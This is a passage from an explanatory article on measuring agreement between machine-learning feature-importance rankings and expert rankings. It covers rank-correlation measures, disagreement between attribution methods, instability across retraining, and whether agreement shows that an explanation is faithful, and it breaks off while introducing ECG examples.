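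Some researchers calculate tau for the top of the list as well as for the whole list. In *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions During Skillful Joint-Action via Machine Learning*, Auletta, Kallen and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict which virtual cow a player would herd next in a game. They built separate networks for expert and novice players, ranked the 48 inputs by SHAP, and compared the expert and novice rankings on all 48 inputs and on the top ten. The average tau was −0.05 for predictions 0.64 seconds ahead and 0.12 for those 1.28 seconds ahead.

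Auletta and colleagues interpret this as little association, but warn in a footnote that non-significant results don't allow conclusions. The warning matters much more for the top ten. If the rankings are unrelated, tau has a standard deviation of 0.10 for 48 features but 0.25 for ten. A value near zero therefore rules out strong agreement on the full list but leaves moderate agreement possible for the top ten.

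Tau also understates how similar the rankings were. For both groups of players, the distances between the player and the cows were nearly always among the five most important kinds of input. But many of the 48 features are the same quantity measured for different cows, and every difference in how the networks order them lowers tau.

### Overlap in the top k

The simplest remedy is to ignore the tail. Let E_k be the experts' k highest-ranked features and M_k the model's. The top-k overlap is

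$$\frac{|E_k\cap M_k|}{k}$$

Schwarzschild and colleagues call this feature agreement. They also use a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts only the features that have the same rank in both top-k lists and again divides by k.

In the sepsis example, the overlap is 0 for the top feature, 1 for the top two and top three, 0.75 for the top four and 0.80 for the top five. Rank agreement for the top three is 1/3, because lactate and blood pressure are swapped. Rank agreement is a harsh measure because it falls to zero if a model puts one extra feature first and otherwise follows the experts exactly, since every later feature is then one place too low.

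Overlap also needs to be compared with chance, because two random rankings of n features share, on average, a fraction k/n of their top k. The Taiwanese model and paediatricians shared three of their top ten features. If both lists covered all 41 features, two random rankings would share at least three of their top ten about 46% of the time, so the overlap is no evidence that the model and the doctors agreed.

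The result can depend heavily on k. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, ranked 50 genes by their Shapley values for predicting breast cancer subtype. They then added three copies of the top gene to the data and measured how far the ranking changed, using a top-k version of Kendall's tau distance. The distance, where 0 means no change, was 1.00 for the top three genes, 0.28 for the top five, 0.13 for the top ten, 0.08 for the top 20 and 0.04 for the top 50. The last figure alone could hide a large change, because even if the top gene in a list of 50 fell to last place, only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4%, would change order.

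### Counting pairs in top-k lists

Overlap ignores the order within the top k. Computing tau on only the features that appear in both lists accounts for order but discards the worst disagreements. Towards Data Science's *RBO v/s Kendall Tau to compare ranked lists of items* gives an example in which tau is 1.0 after the unshared items are deleted, although one item was in different positions in the two original lists.

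Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, propose distances that keep these features. One of them considers every pair of features that appear in at least one of the lists, and treats features missing from a list as ranking below everything on it. There are four cases:

- If both lists contain both features, the pair costs 1 when the orders differ and 0 otherwise.
- If one list contains both features and the other contains only one of them, the second list implies that the one it contains ranks higher. The pair costs 1 if the first list has the opposite order.
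- If each list contains a different one of the two features, the pair costs 1.
- If one list contains both features and the other contains neither, the second list gives no order for them, and the pair costs p, which the researcher sets between 0 and 1.

With D for the number of pairs that cost 1 and U for the number that cost p, the distance and its largest possible value are

$$K^{(p)}=D+pU,\qquad K^{(p)}_{\max}=k^2+p\,k(k-1)$$

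The maximum applies when the two lists share no items. *Partial rankings* (2018) describes the same idea for any rankings with ties, where a pair tied in only one ranking receives a penalty of p. At p = 1/2, a tie in only one list counts as half a reversal, as it does in tau-x.

In the Taiwanese study, the model's top five and the doctors' top five share only cardiovascular disease, which is fifth in both. Pairing each of the model's other four features with each of the doctors' other four gives 16 pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders. Cardiovascular disease adds eight more, because each list ranks it below four features that the other list leaves out, so D is 24. The model's four unshared features form six pairs with one another, as do the doctors' four, so U is 12.

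Similarity, defined as 1 minus the distance divided by its maximum, is 0.04 for a penalty of p = 0, 0.14 for p = 1/2 and 0.20 for p = 1. A larger penalty makes the lists look more alike because it raises the maximum by more than it raises the distance.

Applying an ordinary coefficient to all 41 features, with the unlisted ones tied for last place, would be much worse. Tau-b would be 0.04, but tau-x would be 0.61 because it counts each of the 496 pairs of features missing from both lists as an agreement.

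#### Distances between ranks

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues use another measure from the work of Fagin and his co-authors, based on differences in rank. They give every feature outside the top k the same rank, ℓ = (N + k + 1)/2, which is the average of the remaining places in a list of N. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the ranks in the two lists, then

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\sum_i|\sigma_1(i)-\sigma_2(i)|}{2k\ell-k(k+1)}$$

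For the Taiwanese top fives and N = 41, the similarity is 0.18. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues calculate it for many values of k, up to the whole list, so they don't have to choose one. But the scores for different values of k aren't comparable. The denominator is the distance between two top-k lists that share no features, and such lists can't exist once k is more than half of N. At k = N, a fully reversed list has a similarity of 0.5 rather than 0.

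For long lists without ties, two random orders have an average similarity of about α − α²/3, where α is k/N. This is 0.05 for the top 5% of features, 0.42 for the top half and 0.67 for the whole list. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues report that attribution methods agree more closely at larger k on their regression tasks, but part of that increase would occur even with random rankings. Plotting the chance value beside the similarity would show how large that part is.

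### Rank-biased overlap

A top-k measure treats the kth feature as fully relevant and the next one as irrelevant. Rank-biased overlap, from William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel, replaces this cutoff with weights that fall gradually. If A_d is the top-d overlap, then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Here p is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty p or to p-values. If someone reads both lists from the top and continues after each place with probability p, RBO is the expected overlap where she stops. On average she reads 1/(1 − p) places, which is two for p = 0.5 and ten for p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, the first ten places determine about 86% of the score.

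When two complete lists rank the same features, their overlap is 1 at every depth beyond the end of the lists. With those depths included, RBO in the sepsis example is 0.48 for p = 0.5 and 0.87 for p = 0.9. The first value is low because p = 0.5 gives half the weight to the first place, where the lists have different features.

A random order of the six features would average 0.78, and the reverse of the experts' order would score 0.68, so a score of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) points out that RBO isn't a correlation index. Such an index must reach its minimum, usually −1, when one list is the reverse of the other, but RBO is defined for infinite lists, which can't be reversed. RBO was designed for lists that may differ in length and content, such as search results. When both sides rank the same short list of features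 in full, it can hardly be low unless p is small.

#### Ties in rank-biased overlap

Experts who use tiers leave it unclear which features belong in the top d. Corsi and Urbano show that the original treatment of ties in RBO was incomplete and define three versions:

- **RBO-w** treats tied features as equal.
- **RBO-a** treats their order as unknown and averages RBO over all ways of breaking the ties.
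- **RBO-b** also treats the order as unknown, but corrects for the lost information so that any list scores 1 with itself. It is never lower than RBO-a.

RBO-a and RBO-b thus correspond to tau-a and tau-b. When the experts' ranking places the six sepsis features in three tiers of two, its RBO-a with the model's full ranking is 0.91 at p = 0.9, compared with 0.87 when the experts ranked all six features. Comparing the tiers with themselves would give an RBO-a of only 0.93. RBO-b removes this kind of shortfall from 1.

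### Weighting the pairs in tau

Two other measures keep tau's scale but give more weight to the top of the list.

AP correlation, from Emine Yilmaz, Javed Aslam and Stephen Robertson, takes one list as the reference and evaluates the other against it. It goes down the evaluated list and, for each feature from the second onwards, calculates the share of the features above it that the reference also ranks above it. If C(i) is the number of such features for the one in place i, then

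$$\tau_{AP}=\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1}-1$$

For each feature after the first in the model's ranking, AP correlation takes the share of the features above it that the experts also rank above it. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Suppose there are ten features and the model reverses the experts' top three. The shares for second and third place are 0 and the other seven are 1, so AP correlation is 2 × 7/9 − 1 = 0.56. If the model reverses the bottom three instead, only the last two shares fall below 1, to 7/8 and 7/9, and AP correlation is 0.92. Kendall's tau is 0.87 in both cases. AP correlation assumes that neither ranking contains ties.

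Sebastiano Vigna's weighted tau, the index that *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* introduces, gives each pair of features a weight. Without ties, it is

$$\tau_w=\frac{\sum_{\text{concordant}}w_{ij}-\sum_{\text{discordant}}w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}}w_{ij}}$$

Weighted tau commonly gives a pair of features in places i and j the weight 1/i + 1/j. With ten features, the score is then 0.72 when the top three are reversed and 0.95 when the bottom three are reversed. Ties change the denominator in the same way as in tau-b, so expert tiers cause no special difficulty, an advantage over AP correlation.

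#### Whose top counts?

AP correlation and weighted tau both give more weight to the top of a ranking, so researchers have to choose whether to use the top of the model's ranking or the experts'. In an earlier example, the experts ranked lactate first, and the model ranked it last but kept the other five features in the experts' order. Tau was 0.33. AP correlation is 0.60 if the researchers evaluate the model's list against the experts', because the only error is at the bottom of the model's list, and 0.09 if they evaluate the experts' list against the model's. Weighted tau is 0.49 with weights from the model's ranks and −0.05 with weights from the experts' ranks.

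Both directions are valid, but they measure different things. A hospital should take the weights from the experts' list if it worries that a model overlooks what doctors consider vital, and from the model's list if it worries that the model relies on something strange, because the strange feature will be near the top there. Averaging the two scores is possible, but the average would not show which problem the model has.

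Weights can also depend on the features themselves. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* extends the distance behind Kendall's tau with weights for position and relevance, so that moving a highly relevant item adds more to the distance than moving an irrelevant one. In the sepsis example, a simple version could weight each pair by the product of its two attributions. Tau would fall from 0.60 to 0.45, because lactate and blood pressure have the two largest attributions and are in the wrong order. The retrained model relies almost entirely on blood pressure, so its weights and score would be different, although ordinary tau is the same for both models. The drawback is that the score depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

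### Comparing the measures

The table applies the measures to two lists of ten features. The last column gives the average score for a random order. The other columns are hard to interpret without this baseline.

| Measure | What the researcher chooses | Top three reversed | Bottom three reversed | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | – | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Top-k overlap | k = 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
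| Rank agreement | k = 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Similarity from Fagin and colleagues' pair distance | k = 5, penalty 1/2 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Rank-biased overlap | p = 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Weighted tau | Weights 1/i + 1/j, and whose ranks set them | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0 |
| AP correlation | Which list is the reference | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0 |

A team that tried all seven measures could report the same reversal of the top three as perfect agreement (1.00) or as a moderate correlation (0.56). It should therefore choose a measure and its settings before it sees the model's ranking, based on how people will use the explanation. Top-five overlap fits well if a screen shows doctors the five most important features in no particular order. Weighted tau or rank-biased overlap is more suitable for a ranked list that doctors read from the top. Ordinary tau is appropriate when every place matters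 equally, which is more plausible for six carefully chosen features than for all 41 columns of a hospital database.

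## Why one model can yield several orderings

Besides choosing a coefficient in advance, a team has to choose which list represents the model. Different attribution methods can rank the same model's features differently, and the ranking can also change between training runs on the same data or between kinds of model with similar accuracy. The tau between the model's list and the experts' list therefore depends on choices the team may have made before it asked any expert.

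There is a limit to how much these choices can matter. If E is the experts' ordering, A and B are two model orderings, and none has ties, then

$$|\tau(E,A)-\tau(E,B)|\le 1-\tau(A,B)$$

If two model orderings have a tau of 0.9 with each other, their taus with any panel differ by at most 0.1. If they have a tau of 0.2, the difference could be as large as 0.8. In general, the difference can't exceed one minus the tau between the two orderings. This is because the number of discordant pairs is the smallest number of neighbour swaps that turns one list into the other, and going through a third list can't reduce that number. Researchers can calculate this limit before they recruit any doctors.

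### Methods that measure different things

Even a simple linear model can yield several orderings. Suppose a sepsis score is 2 × lactate + 3 × temperature + 0.2 × age. The Gradient method reports how fast the score changes with each feature. Gradient × Input multiplies that rate by the patient's value for that feature. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies the rate by the difference between the patient's value and the average.

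| Feature | Patient | Average | Gradient | Gradient × Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38 | 37 | 3 | 114 | 3 |
| Age (years) | 80 | 60 | 0.2 | 16 | 4 |

If a doctor ranks lactate first, age second and temperature third, that ranking has a tau of 1 with SHAP, −0.33 with Gradient and −1 with Gradient × Input. All three methods describe the model correctly. Gradient gives the effect of increasing a feature by one unit, so measuring age in decades instead of years would multiply age's attribution by ten. Gradient × Input compares the patient with someone whose values are all zero, including a body temperature of 0°C, while SHAP compares the patient with the average patient. Shifting every feature to have an average of zero would make Gradient × Input and SHAP agree here, but Gradient would still differ.

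Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much such methods disagree in practice. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for tables, news text and images. One neural network used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, would label a defendant high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods applied to this network, Spearman's rho between the two feature rankings was negative for some defendants.

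The methods probably disagree because they are defined differently, not because of sampling noise. The team increased the number of samples until the attributions barely changed, and it calculated exact Shapley values for the seven COMPAS features. Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Agreement between the two pairs was poor. On a linear model, Gradient and SmoothGrad return the slope, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero return the slope times the input value.

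The results also depended on how the researchers divided the input. For images split into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP had an average rho of 0.90. For single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rho of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that attribution methods may disagree more as the number of features grows. They base this partly on finding that methods gave fewer features the same rank on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS. Some of that drop would occur by chance, since two random orderings give a feature the same rank 14% of the time with seven features and 5% with 20.

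#### What practitioners do about it

The same team interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods to explain a prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate online study, 25 participants looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another 32% concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition.

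In the paper's best-known result, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. The responses came from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no clear answer; and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study is good evidence that practitioners lacked a shared procedure in 2022, but it included too few people to estimate how common each habit was.

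#### Agreement between methods is not a test of quality

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Michael Neely and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare six kinds of explanation for language models and found that the explanations mostly disagreed. Earlier researchers had used low correlations with other methods as evidence against attention weights as explanations. Neely and colleagues objected that rank correlation doesn't measure how good an attribution method is, and recommended direct diagnostic tests instead.

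This objection is convincing because a low tau between LIME and attention is evidence against attention only if LIME is right. In the linear example, the three methods disagree even though all are correct. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw.

Later comparisons don't always show strong disagreement. *Machine Learning Workflow to Explain Black-box Models for Early Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Bloch and Friedrich, 2022) found moderate to strong correlations between Shapley values and older measures of feature importance. A team therefore needs to measure the disagreement for its own model.

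### Features that trade places between training runs

Retraining can also reorder features, especially when two of them carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, study this in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. It works roughly as follows:

1. The first tree looks for the split that best separates the outcomes. If two features are almost interchangeable, splitting on either works about equally well, and a small accident of the random sample decides between them.
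2. Each later tree corrects the errors that remain. The chosen feature has already explained much of what the two features share, so the other has less left to add.
3. The model therefore uses the chosen feature more, and SHAP gives it a larger attribution.
4. Another random seed draws another sample, and the other feature may win.

Under idealised assumptions, the preprint derives a ratio of 1/(1 − r²) between the two attributions, where r is the features' correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a ratio of 5.3. In simulations, the chosen feature had only 2.0 times as many splits with one-split trees and 1.3 times as many with trees of depth three, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

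The lasso tends to keep one of two near-duplicate features and drop the other. A random forest trains its trees independently, so different trees can split on different features, and the forest as a whole divides the importance more evenly between them.

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on data about 569 breast tumours with 30 features. Two measures of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between runs. A random order would give about 50%, but two runs would also disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) if one feature ranked higher in 60% of runs.

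Correlation alone doesn't make two features swap ranks. One pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2% of comparisons because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the team found three correlated pairs but no unstable pairs.

Each of the 50 runs also used a different split into training and test patients, so the swaps weren't all due to retraining. Fixing the split reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435. For neural networks, retraining made far more pairs unstable than sampling noise in SHAP did. Repeating KernelSHAP on one fixed network made 11% of pairs unstable, compared with 87% when training 20 networks.

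#### What a swap does to tau

Near-duplicate features can change rank a lot between runs, because the one the model relies on less may fall far down the list. Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example records both systolic and mean blood pressure. Both runs below make almost the same predictions.

| Feature | Expert rank | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
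| Systolic pressure | 2 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Mean pressure | 3 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Breathing rate | 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Age | 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Temperature | 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| White cell count | 7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Tau-a with the experts** | | **0.43** | **0.33** | **0.57** |

Tau is 0.43 for the first run and 0.33 for the second because the experts happened to rank systolic pressure higher. A team that trained only one model would report one of these values without knowing the other.

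In the breast cancer data, two runs disagreed on an average of 37 of the 435 pairs, which is a tau of 0.83 if there are no ties. The inequality above then implies that, for any expert ordering, the taus of two typical runs with that ordering could differ by at most about 0.17. So the most unstable pair is a poor guide to how stable the whole ordering is.

#### The impossibility claim

The preprint's main theorem is that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties:

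- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in the model.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** it contains no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for some pair of features, the procedure can produce one model in which the first feature ranks higher and another in which the second does. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If it is also stable, it puts the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

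The proof is correct but nearly restates its assumption. It is harder to establish how often real models disagree in this way. Caraker and colleagues show that models must disagree if the two features play identical roles in the data, the training procedure treats them alike, and their attributions are never exactly equal. Real features rarely meet the first condition exactly, and the loan data show that correlated features can have a stable order. The title's "under collinearity" (strong correlation between features) is therefore too broad. A hospital that keeps one fixed model can also have a faithful and complete ranking for that model, because the ranking doesn't have to fit other models.

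The three independent researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models. The preprint doesn't mention peer review.

Its survey of 77 public datasets found at least one unstable correlated pair in 68% of them. The team calls this figure conservative because 20 models per dataset are too few to detect many unstable pairs. But the test can also count stable pairs as unstable. It classifies a pair as unstable if the less common order appears in at least 3 of the 20 models. If that order has a true probability of 5%, below the survey's 10% threshold, this still happens 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 30 independent pairs of this kind would have a 90% chance of being wrongly counted as unstable.

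### Different kinds of model

Models with similar accuracy can rely on different features even when they make the same prediction. In a linear model, every extra unit of lactate has the same effect, while in a tree, lactate can matter mainly above some threshold or in patients with low blood pressure.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a March preprint with no mention of peer review, compares the SHAP attributions of four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets. It covers only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. Spearman's rho averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Across all pairs, rho was below 0.5 in 35% of the comparisons.

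The models were only roughly equal. Logistic regression averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 82% to 83% for the others. Two models that predict the same class can also give it very different probabilities.

Part of the gap between model types may also come from the attribution methods, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. When it used LIME for both on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of local linear models, which is also plausible.

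In a further experiment, XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a rho of exactly 1, probably because the models were identical. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost ignores the seed unless it samples rows or columns at random. The result is therefore weak evidence that retraining has no effect. Retraining had a large effect when it did change the model. Two neural networks had an average rho of 0.55, barely above the 0.51 to 0.53 for models of different types.

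#### Do the reliability thresholds carry over?

In a preprint, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rho over all pairs of models that make the same prediction. A score above 0.7 means the explanation is probably stable, and a score below 0.5 means nobody should treat any one explanation as definitive. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana warns that these results come from the same datasets as the thresholds.

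A bigger problem is that the score depends on which models the team includes. The study's average correlations imply the following average scores.

| Models included | Average score |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost (all gradient boosting) | 0.72 |
| The same three and a random forest | 0.66 |
| All four and logistic regression | 0.56 |
| XGBoost and logistic regression | 0.43 |

A team could move the average from "stable" to "not definitive" without changing the data or the model it plans to use. The number of features also matters, because two random orderings of four features have a rho above 0.7 in 4 of 24 cases (17%), but this almost never happens with 20 features.

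The thresholds are even less suitable for comparisons with experts. They apply to rho, and for long lists with roughly normal scores, rhos of 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to taus of only about 0.35 and 0.51. The score also ranks signed attributions, so a feature that strongly lowers the predicted risk comes last, whereas an expert ranking by importance would put it near the top. Averaging the correlations between several models is a useful check, but each team would have to set its own thresholds.

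### Reporting a range of taus

Experts need to rank the features only once, and researchers can then compare that ranking with any number of model orderings. For example, applying three attribution methods to 20 training runs of each of three kinds of model gives 180 values of tau.

Researchers should keep the sources of variation separate. For a claim about one deployed model, only the attribution method should vary. Retraining and resampling matter for claims about a way of building models. A claim about which features predict sepsis in general also calls for comparing different kinds of model with similar accuracy.

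A report might read: "For boosted trees with SHAP, the median tau with the panel was 0.52 over 20 runs, with a range of 0.41 to 0.60. With permutation importance, the median was 0.35." A single range for all 180 taus would not show whether the differences came from the method or the training run.

### Picking the method that matches best

If a team has several orderings and reports only the one that agrees best with the experts, the reported tau is biased upwards, because the highest of several taus is partly due to chance. Some practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues already choose in a similar way, favouring the explanation that matches their intuition.

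With six features, a random ordering has a 6.8% chance of reaching the sepsis example's tau of 0.60. The best of ten independent random orderings has a 51% chance. Orderings from one model are usually related, so the gain from picking the best is smaller in practice, though still present. If six methods have taus that vary independently around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest tau will average about 0.63.

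A permutation test can correct for trying several model orderings and reporting the one with the highest tau. The team shuffles the experts' ranking, computes tau between the shuffled ranking and every model ordering it tried, and keeps the highest value. It repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose highest tau is at least as high as the best tau with the unshuffled ranking. Because every shuffle uses the same model orderings, the test accounts for how similar they are.

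A team could also use half of the panel to choose the method and report the method's tau with the other half. This removes the bias from individual doctors' quirks but not the preference for explanations that look right to doctors in general, so it could still favour a method that hides a model's reliance on something strange. A team that wants faithful attributions should choose the method with a test that doesn't involve experts, such as the deletion test from the freight study.

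### Grouping features and averaging models

Some of this instability is avoidable. If near-duplicate features cause most of the swaps, a team can combine them into one feature or average the attributions over many models, and the resulting ranking may be stable enough to compare with an expert's.

In the sepsis example, averaging the two runs gives systolic and mean pressure 0.17 each and raises tau-a to 0.57. The tie is reasonable because the runs provide no basis for ranking either first. But blood pressure now ranks below breathing rate (0.18) only because the hospital recorded it twice. Combining the two measurements restores blood pressure's full 0.34 and the original six-feature list, with a tau of 0.60. For a real model, researchers should add the two attributions for each patient before taking absolute values, because attributions with opposite signs partly cancel.

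Bloch and Friedrich used both grouping and feature selection to keep correlated features from distorting their explanations of Alzheimer's models. The selected features correspond to brain areas that earlier research had linked to the disease. Selection gives a shorter and cleaner list, but when two features are nearly interchangeable, the one it keeps may depend on the sample. In that case, the instability affects which features are listed rather than their order.

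Getting a stable ordering can require averaging over many models. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues reduced the swap rate within groups of correlated features from 19% to 4% by averaging over 25 models. For the two measures of tumour size, it fell only from 45% to 30%. They report a rate of zero for averages of 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was only one possible average and no other to compare it with. Their formula suggests that the two tumour-size measures need about 120 models to reduce the chance of a wrong order to 5%.

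The average also describes a training procedure, not the model that a hospital uses. If the deployed model relies almost entirely on systolic pressure, an average over 120 models will still divide the attribution between systolic and mean pressure. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and recommend also reporting the single model's attributions, with a warning, when someone needs to debug that model.

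Grouping has a similar drawback. The experts have to rank the same groups that are used for the model's attributions, and the team has to decide how strongly two features must correlate before it combines them. That threshold affects the length of the list and therefore tau. The team also can't tell from a tau of 0.60 for the combined list which blood-pressure reading the model uses, which would matter on a ward whose monitors record only one of them.

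## Whether agreement shows that an explanation or a model is right

A team that reports close agreement between a model and experts usually wants to conclude that the model reasons soundly. That argument needs four premises:

1. The model ordering and the expert ordering agree.
2. The attributions are faithful to the model.
3. The expert ordering is right for this prediction task.
4. A model that weighs features in the right order uses them correctly.

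If all four are true, the conclusion follows. But a rank correlation measures only the first, and the others need evidence of their own.

### Whether the attributions are faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgment should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Experts can describe what a model should do, but not what it does. A good explanation method also has to explain a model's mistakes. If a model rates a healthy child as high-risk because of a coding error, a faithful explanation should look wrong to a paediatrician.

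In the invented example below, a wrong explanation matches the experts better than the right one. Lactate, blood pressure and breathing rate often reach the hospital's database late, so a sepsis model relies mainly on age and temperature. The model is a simple sum, so the team can calculate its attributions exactly. The wrong explanation is made without using the model, by ranking the features by how strongly their final values correlate with sepsis.

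| Feature | Expert rank | True attribution | Correlation with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Breathing rate | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Age | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temperature | 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Tau with the experts** | | **−0.40** | **1.00** |

The rival explanation agrees perfectly with the experts because both describe the disease. A team that trusted it would not notice how little the model uses lactate. Developers can also make explanations look plausible on purpose, for example by training a text generator on human-written explanations.

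Agreement can still reasonably count as evidence. An accurate model has to use features that predict the outcome, experts know many of those features, and a meaningless explanation would rarely match the experts by luck. With six features, a random ordering reaches a tau of at least 0.60 only 6.8% of the time. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being faithful, faithful attributions would reach 0.60 in 40% of cases, and unfaithful attributions are random orderings. A tau of at least 0.60 then raises the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 85%.

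Unfaithful attributions may instead tend to follow correlations with the disease, which is a more worrying possibility than random orderings. If so, they might reach 0.60 in half of all cases, and the same result would lower the probability of faithfulness to 44%. Agreement can therefore help rule out a broken explanation, but not one that describes the disease instead of the model.

Better decisions by users wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the explanation looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

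#### Measuring both properties

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) measured plausibility and faithfulness separately for 16 methods of explaining how neural networks grade brain tumours from MRI scans. Six neurosurgeons, most still in training, rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own judgment. To test faithfulness, the team ran a deletion test like the one in the freight study and compared the fall in accuracy with the effect of random removal.

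Across the 16 methods, the doctors' published ratings had almost no rank correlation with the faithfulness scores (tau-b = −0.05). LIME had the highest faithfulness score, 0.37, but the doctors gave it an average rating of only 0.1 out of 1. The Gradient method had one of the two lowest faithfulness scores, 0.05, but a rating of 0.6. The ratings are weak evidence, though, because the doctors saw explanations for only two scans and barely agreed with one another.

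Jin and colleagues also ran a second faithfulness test on synthetic scans, where they knew which features the network relied on. Tau-b between the doctors' ratings and the scores from this test is 0.23, which is also within the range expected by chance for 16 methods. LIME ranked first in the deletion test but 13th in this one. The two tests used different networks, which could explain part of the change.

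Tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results even for a single model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two tests rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of its criteria are sufficiency, which measures how well the highlighted features alone preserve the model's output, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes without them. Suppose an alarm sounds when either lactate or blood pressure is abnormal, and a patient has both abnormalities. An explanation that highlights only lactate scores perfectly on sufficiency, because lactate alone still sets off the alarm, but zero on comprehensiveness, because the alarm also sounds without lactate.

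This is a good reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do. They point out that every explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find a case where it fails. They suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

Simple tests can still catch serious failures. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a risk-scoring system that flagged the right cases but whose explanations attributed the scores to geography instead of the behaviour that drove them. The error came from correlated features and appeared in audit documents. It was discovered when changing the geography feature barely changed the predictions. Pandey is an independent researcher and gives no data for this case, but the check he describes is easy to run.

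### Whether the experts' order is right for the task

When experts and a model disagree, there is a good reason to trust the experts: their rules often come from decades of practice with many kinds of patients, while the model may have learned from one hospital's records. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, are a good test because cardiologists have written down rules for reading them. In each heartbeat, a small P wave appears as the upper chambers activate, a tall QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. A standard ECG shows the heartbeat from 12 angles, called leads.

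Mehari, Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, compared 20 feature rankings with a textbook's rules for three conditions:

- **First-degree atrioventricular (AV) block**, in which signals pass slowly from the upper to the lower chambers. The rule uses one feature, the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex.
- **Right bundle branch block**, in which signals reach the right lower chamber late. The rules use seven features of the QRS complex.
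- **Left bundle branch block**, the equivalent on the left. The rules use 14 features of the QRS complex.

For each condition, the researchers used between 1,072 and 1,592 records, half of them from healthy people, and 117 measurements that cardiologists typically consider. Twelve of the rankings came from applying SHAP, LIME and permutation importance to four kinds of model. Three others came from a model's internal workings, and five used only the data.

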